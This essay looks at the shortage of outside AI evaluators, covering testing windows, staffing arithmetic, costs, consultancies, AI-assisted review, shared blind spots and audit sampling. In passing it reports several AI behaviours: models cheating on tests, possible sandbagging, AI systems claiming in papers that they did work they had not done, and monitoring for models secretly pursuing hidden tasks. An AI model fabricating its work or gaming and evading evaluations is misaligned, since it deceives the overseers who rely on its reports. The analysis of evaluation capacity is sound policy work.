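People still have to design AI evaluations because models can't yet do it well. Demand for evaluators rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, as six companies pledged in the White House accord to work with an outside evaluator, and Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting evaluators for months at a time. A shortage of evaluators limits how many models they can test. It also limits how good the tests are, because a team that hurries from one launch to the next has little time to improve them.

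### Testing windows and shared access

The EU's code of practice and AEF-1 suggest that a serious evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Evaluators usually get less. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists access times that labs and evaluators have published. miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. SecureBio had eight days with two early versions of GPT-5.5.

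The published dates don't show a steady decline in the time evaluators get to test models. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, then about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5 in 2025. But these dates stop in April 2026 and cover only models whose testing time somebody disclosed, so the testers who told Axios in July 2026 that their time had shrunk from weeks to days may well be right.

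Evaluators given too little time may produce no assessment. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second version two days later. It gave Anthropic no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

Axios reports that evaluators also often have to share a single, usage-limited API connection with other testers. Labs' own staff can work on a much larger scale. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described an Anthropic employee launching a thousand copies of a model at once in 2024 to test its hacking ability.

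Suppose an evaluator wants six attempts at each of 100 tasks, and every attempt takes eight hours. The test takes eight hours if a thousand copies of the model can run at once. If the limit is 20 copies, it takes ten days, or 20 days if another evaluator is using half the limit. Labs could fix this without anyone hiring more staff by giving each evaluator a separate connection and a higher limit. Longer testing windows would burden labs more, because employees have to supervise the work and a launch may slip.

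### How many people would it take?

Suppose six labs each release six models a year, and evaluators test each model in five areas, such as biology, hacking, automated AI research, scheming and safeguards. (OpenAI already uses different outside specialists for different risk areas.) If each test takes four people three weeks, a year's testing takes 6 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,160 person-weeks, or about 47 person-years at 46 working weeks a year.

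The answer depends heavily on how thorough the tests are and which models they cover:

| Illustrative assumption | Person-weeks | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks per test, released models only | 2,160 | 47 |
| Three working days per test | 432 | 9 |
| 20 working days per test | 2,880 | 63 |
| Three weeks per test, plus an equal number of internal models | 4,320 | 94 |
| Four people per area stay in every lab all year | 5,520 | 120 |

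Three-day testing windows reduce the work to nine person-years, so a lab that keeps windows short also hides the shortage of evaluators. Keeping evaluators at a lab all year takes the most staff, but it is more useful than it may seem because they can examine internal models and monitoring as well as new releases.

These averages also understate peak demand. Each release keeps 20 people busy for three weeks, so if four labs release models at about the same time, testing them takes 80 people at once. Spare staff in one specialty also can't cover a shortage in another, because a biologist can't do a hacker's work.

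METR has roughly 35 employees, not all of whom run evaluations. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described it as a 30-person organisation in April 2026, so it doesn't seem to be growing very fast. It has placed six people, about a sixth of its staff, inside Anthropic. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will supply two person-years of work over four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks.

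An evaluator can also grow without doing many more evaluations. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists evaluations as Apollo's second research priority, behind studying how scheming arises, because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo was also hiring for its monitoring product and opening an office in Washington. These may be good uses of its staff, but they leave fewer people to evaluate the next model release.

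Even 120 evaluators would be few compared with the labs' staff. Anthropic alone had 3,000 employees in late 2025, according to *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025). Public figures for the size of the labs' own testing teams are scarce, so it is hard to say by how much they outnumber outside evaluators.

### Money, salaries and training

METR, which has found recruiting harder than fundraising, has advertised jobs paying up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money". METR has $71 million in new commitments, but the field as a whole has no settled way of funding itself.

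Salaries would probably cost less than running the models. Paying 47 evaluators METR's top advertised salary would cost about $24 million a year. Running 100 tasks at the highest spending limit METR has used would cost $6 million per model, or $216 million for 36 releases. Most tests are cheaper, and labs often provide the computing for free.

The labs could easily afford all of it. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion. At that rate, METR's $71 million is about nine hours of revenue. The $240 million for salaries and computing is about 0.35% of a year's revenue, and Anthropic's commitment in the Accenture deal, if spent evenly, is about 0.3%.

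Higher pay mostly attracts people who already have the skills, many of whom work for labs or other evaluators. Training new evaluators takes time, and at the current pace each lab will make about six releases during a one-year course. Kalkar and colleagues propose a professional certificate with regular retesting, and would hide some test cases in evaluators' ordinary work to see how they perform when they don't know they are being assessed. They add that nobody has yet set the criteria for such a certificate or created the institutions to award it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends certificates at several levels with specialist endorsements, which could let new evaluators do simpler work sooner.

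### What large consultancies can add

A large consultancy can assemble a team of a hundred much faster than METR can. It also has procedures for protecting confidential documents, reviewing its own work and keeping records. Small evaluators will need these too if regulators start to rely on their reports.

Consultancies are much less likely to have people who can get a frontier model to show its full ability. Accenture acquired specialists by buying Faculty, but that didn't add anyone to the field. Accenture and Anthropic say their money will build capacity. The number of new evaluators they train will measure that better than the amount they commit.

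Consultants could still save specialists time, because much of the work inside a lab requires care more than rare skill. This includes checking whether monitoring was switched on, whether staff followed the safety framework, and whether incident records are complete. If a quarter of the work in the basic estimate is like this, consultants could save specialists almost 12 person-years.

Their other weakness is that they do a lot of business with technology companies. Kalkar and colleagues propose banning evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. That ban might not affect Accenture, whose business group with Anthropic sells Claude-based services to other companies. A rule to keep evaluators independent of labs would also have to cover selling a lab's products.

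### AI agents as evaluators' assistants

AI agents might increase a small team's output more than hiring can. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, AI agents read far more material than the three investigators could have, but the agents made serious mistakes.

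This sort of review works best when a person can easily check what the AI finds. If an agent flags a transcript in which a model seems to have copied a hidden answer, a researcher can read the passage and decide. The agent's misses are harder to catch because nobody routinely reads the transcripts it doesn't flag. Evaluators can estimate how much it misses by reading a random sample of them.

AI is less useful for judging whether a lab's argument is good, which is a large part of reviewing a risk report. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Risk reports make a different kind of argument, but reviewing them requires some of the same judgment.

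Another problem is that an AI evaluator may be judging its own work, as in a Carnegie Mellon University test described by Inc. Russia. Ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open scientific problems, and nine AI systems wrote a paper on each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then checked all 135 papers four times each, which would have taken human experts a very long time. It found problems with scientific integrity in 114, usually because the system that wrote the paper described work it hadn't done. Of the 21 papers it cleared, 11 were its own and six were by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

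Astra may have been the best system in the test, but it may also have been too lenient on papers that resembled what it would have written. Human scientists agreed with it about the quality of the work in roughly two-thirds of cases, but that overall figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know whether the scientists disagreed with Astra more often about OpenAI's papers than about the others, and to have another company's model judge the same papers.

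Using another company's model is harder before a release. METR tested whether one model could catch another secretly pursuing a second task, and found that the reviewer's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the model it was monitoring. Evaluators therefore want a strong reviewer, and the strongest may be the model they are testing or its immediate predecessor. A lab is also unlikely to let them send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor's servers. They could run an open-weight model on the lab's machines, but it would often be weaker.

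A reasonable compromise is to use two reviewers, a strong one from the same lab and an open-weight one from elsewhere, and have people read the cases where they disagree. People should also read some cases where they agree, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

### A few evaluators with the same methods, or many of uneven quality

Human evaluators can share blind spots too. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and The Indian Express reports that AI companies have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. Using the same method on every lab makes comparisons possible, but a flaw in the method affects every lab's results.

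*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Such ties also encourage the "monoculture" that staff at the Center for Democracy and Technology warned about.

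Adding evaluators helps less if they share blind spots. Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault. If five evaluators make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if there is a 20% chance that the fault is of a kind no evaluator thinks to look for, the chance that they all miss it is at least 20%, however many evaluators the lab invites.

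Many more small evaluators would bring in different ideas, but their quality would vary and buyers might not be able to tell which were good. Competition could also make them more lenient. Kalkar and colleagues suggest licensing evaluators only for particular kinds of work, and letting specialists form a consortium in which one organisation is responsible for the result. A small biology group could then take part without expertise in hacking.

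A second team is probably more useful if it uses different methods than if it repeats the first team's work. In the basic estimate, getting a second opinion on every release in one of the five areas would take about nine more person-years. That seems a good use of scarce evaluators if they work in the area where a mistake would be most dangerous.

### Can six people audit a frontier lab?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag after Anthropic gave METR internal access. He welcomed the access but objected to Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice. Krell expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee faces. In security audits of large organisations,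 he has seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they had time to reach but leave the rest unexamined.

Random sampling is a partial answer. By the 3/n rule, 300 randomly chosen records without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 1%, whether the lab has 10,000 records or 10 million. Krell's auditors looked where they had time to, rather than choosing records at random. Six people each reading ten records a day can finish a random sample of 300 in a working week. But the sample will probably miss a single catastrophic incident among millions of harmless records, and some records are too long for anyone to read ten a day.

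Evaluators also need a complete list to sample from, which the lab keeps. Requiring labs to supply evidence would help. For GPT-5, METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. A law could go further and require each lab to list its training runs, internal models and monitoring alerts, with a senior employee personally responsible for the list. Thousands of lab employees would then do the searching and sorting, so the six evaluators could spend their time checking.

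A lab could still leave something out, so the duty would need a penalty for false answers. Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank examiner can insist on seeing a document. Enforcing the duty would require a similar power.

Evaluators can also save time by checking some things less often than others. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated checks of things that change daily, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a lab makes safety decisions. They also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This would keep people from relying on outdated findings, but it would also create more work for evaluators.

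Krell is right that six people can't vouch for a whole company. They can check a few precise claims, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the firm's work at OpenAI in those terms. A sound answer on those claims isn't approval of everything else. Krell's own test is whether Anthropic lets in more evaluators as its models become more capable.

### Smaller labs and open-weight models

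When evaluators are scarce, they go to the companies with the strongest models. Smaller developers get much less attention, and they may also have less testing expertise. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced in 2025 that developers of any size could test their models with Scale AI and choose whether to share the results with government institutes. A small company that uses such a service doesn't have to build its own tests, but a company that wants to hide problems with its model can choose not to use it.

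A light check of smaller developers would take little staff time. If ten developers each released two models a year, and two people spent a week testing each model in each of the two most worrying areas, the work would take 80 person-weeks, or less than two person-years. Evaluators could then do a fuller evaluation of any model that did unexpectedly well on a dangerous task.

Open-weight models are in some ways easier to test. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without permission, a usage limit or a deadline, and can retrain it to remove its refusals. METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement, and the Carnegie Mellon test included three systems from Chinese companies. But these tests happen after release, when the developer can no longer take back copies of the weights. Testing before release therefore matters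 more for these models than for those that a lab keeps on its own servers, where it can still add a safeguard or switch the model off.
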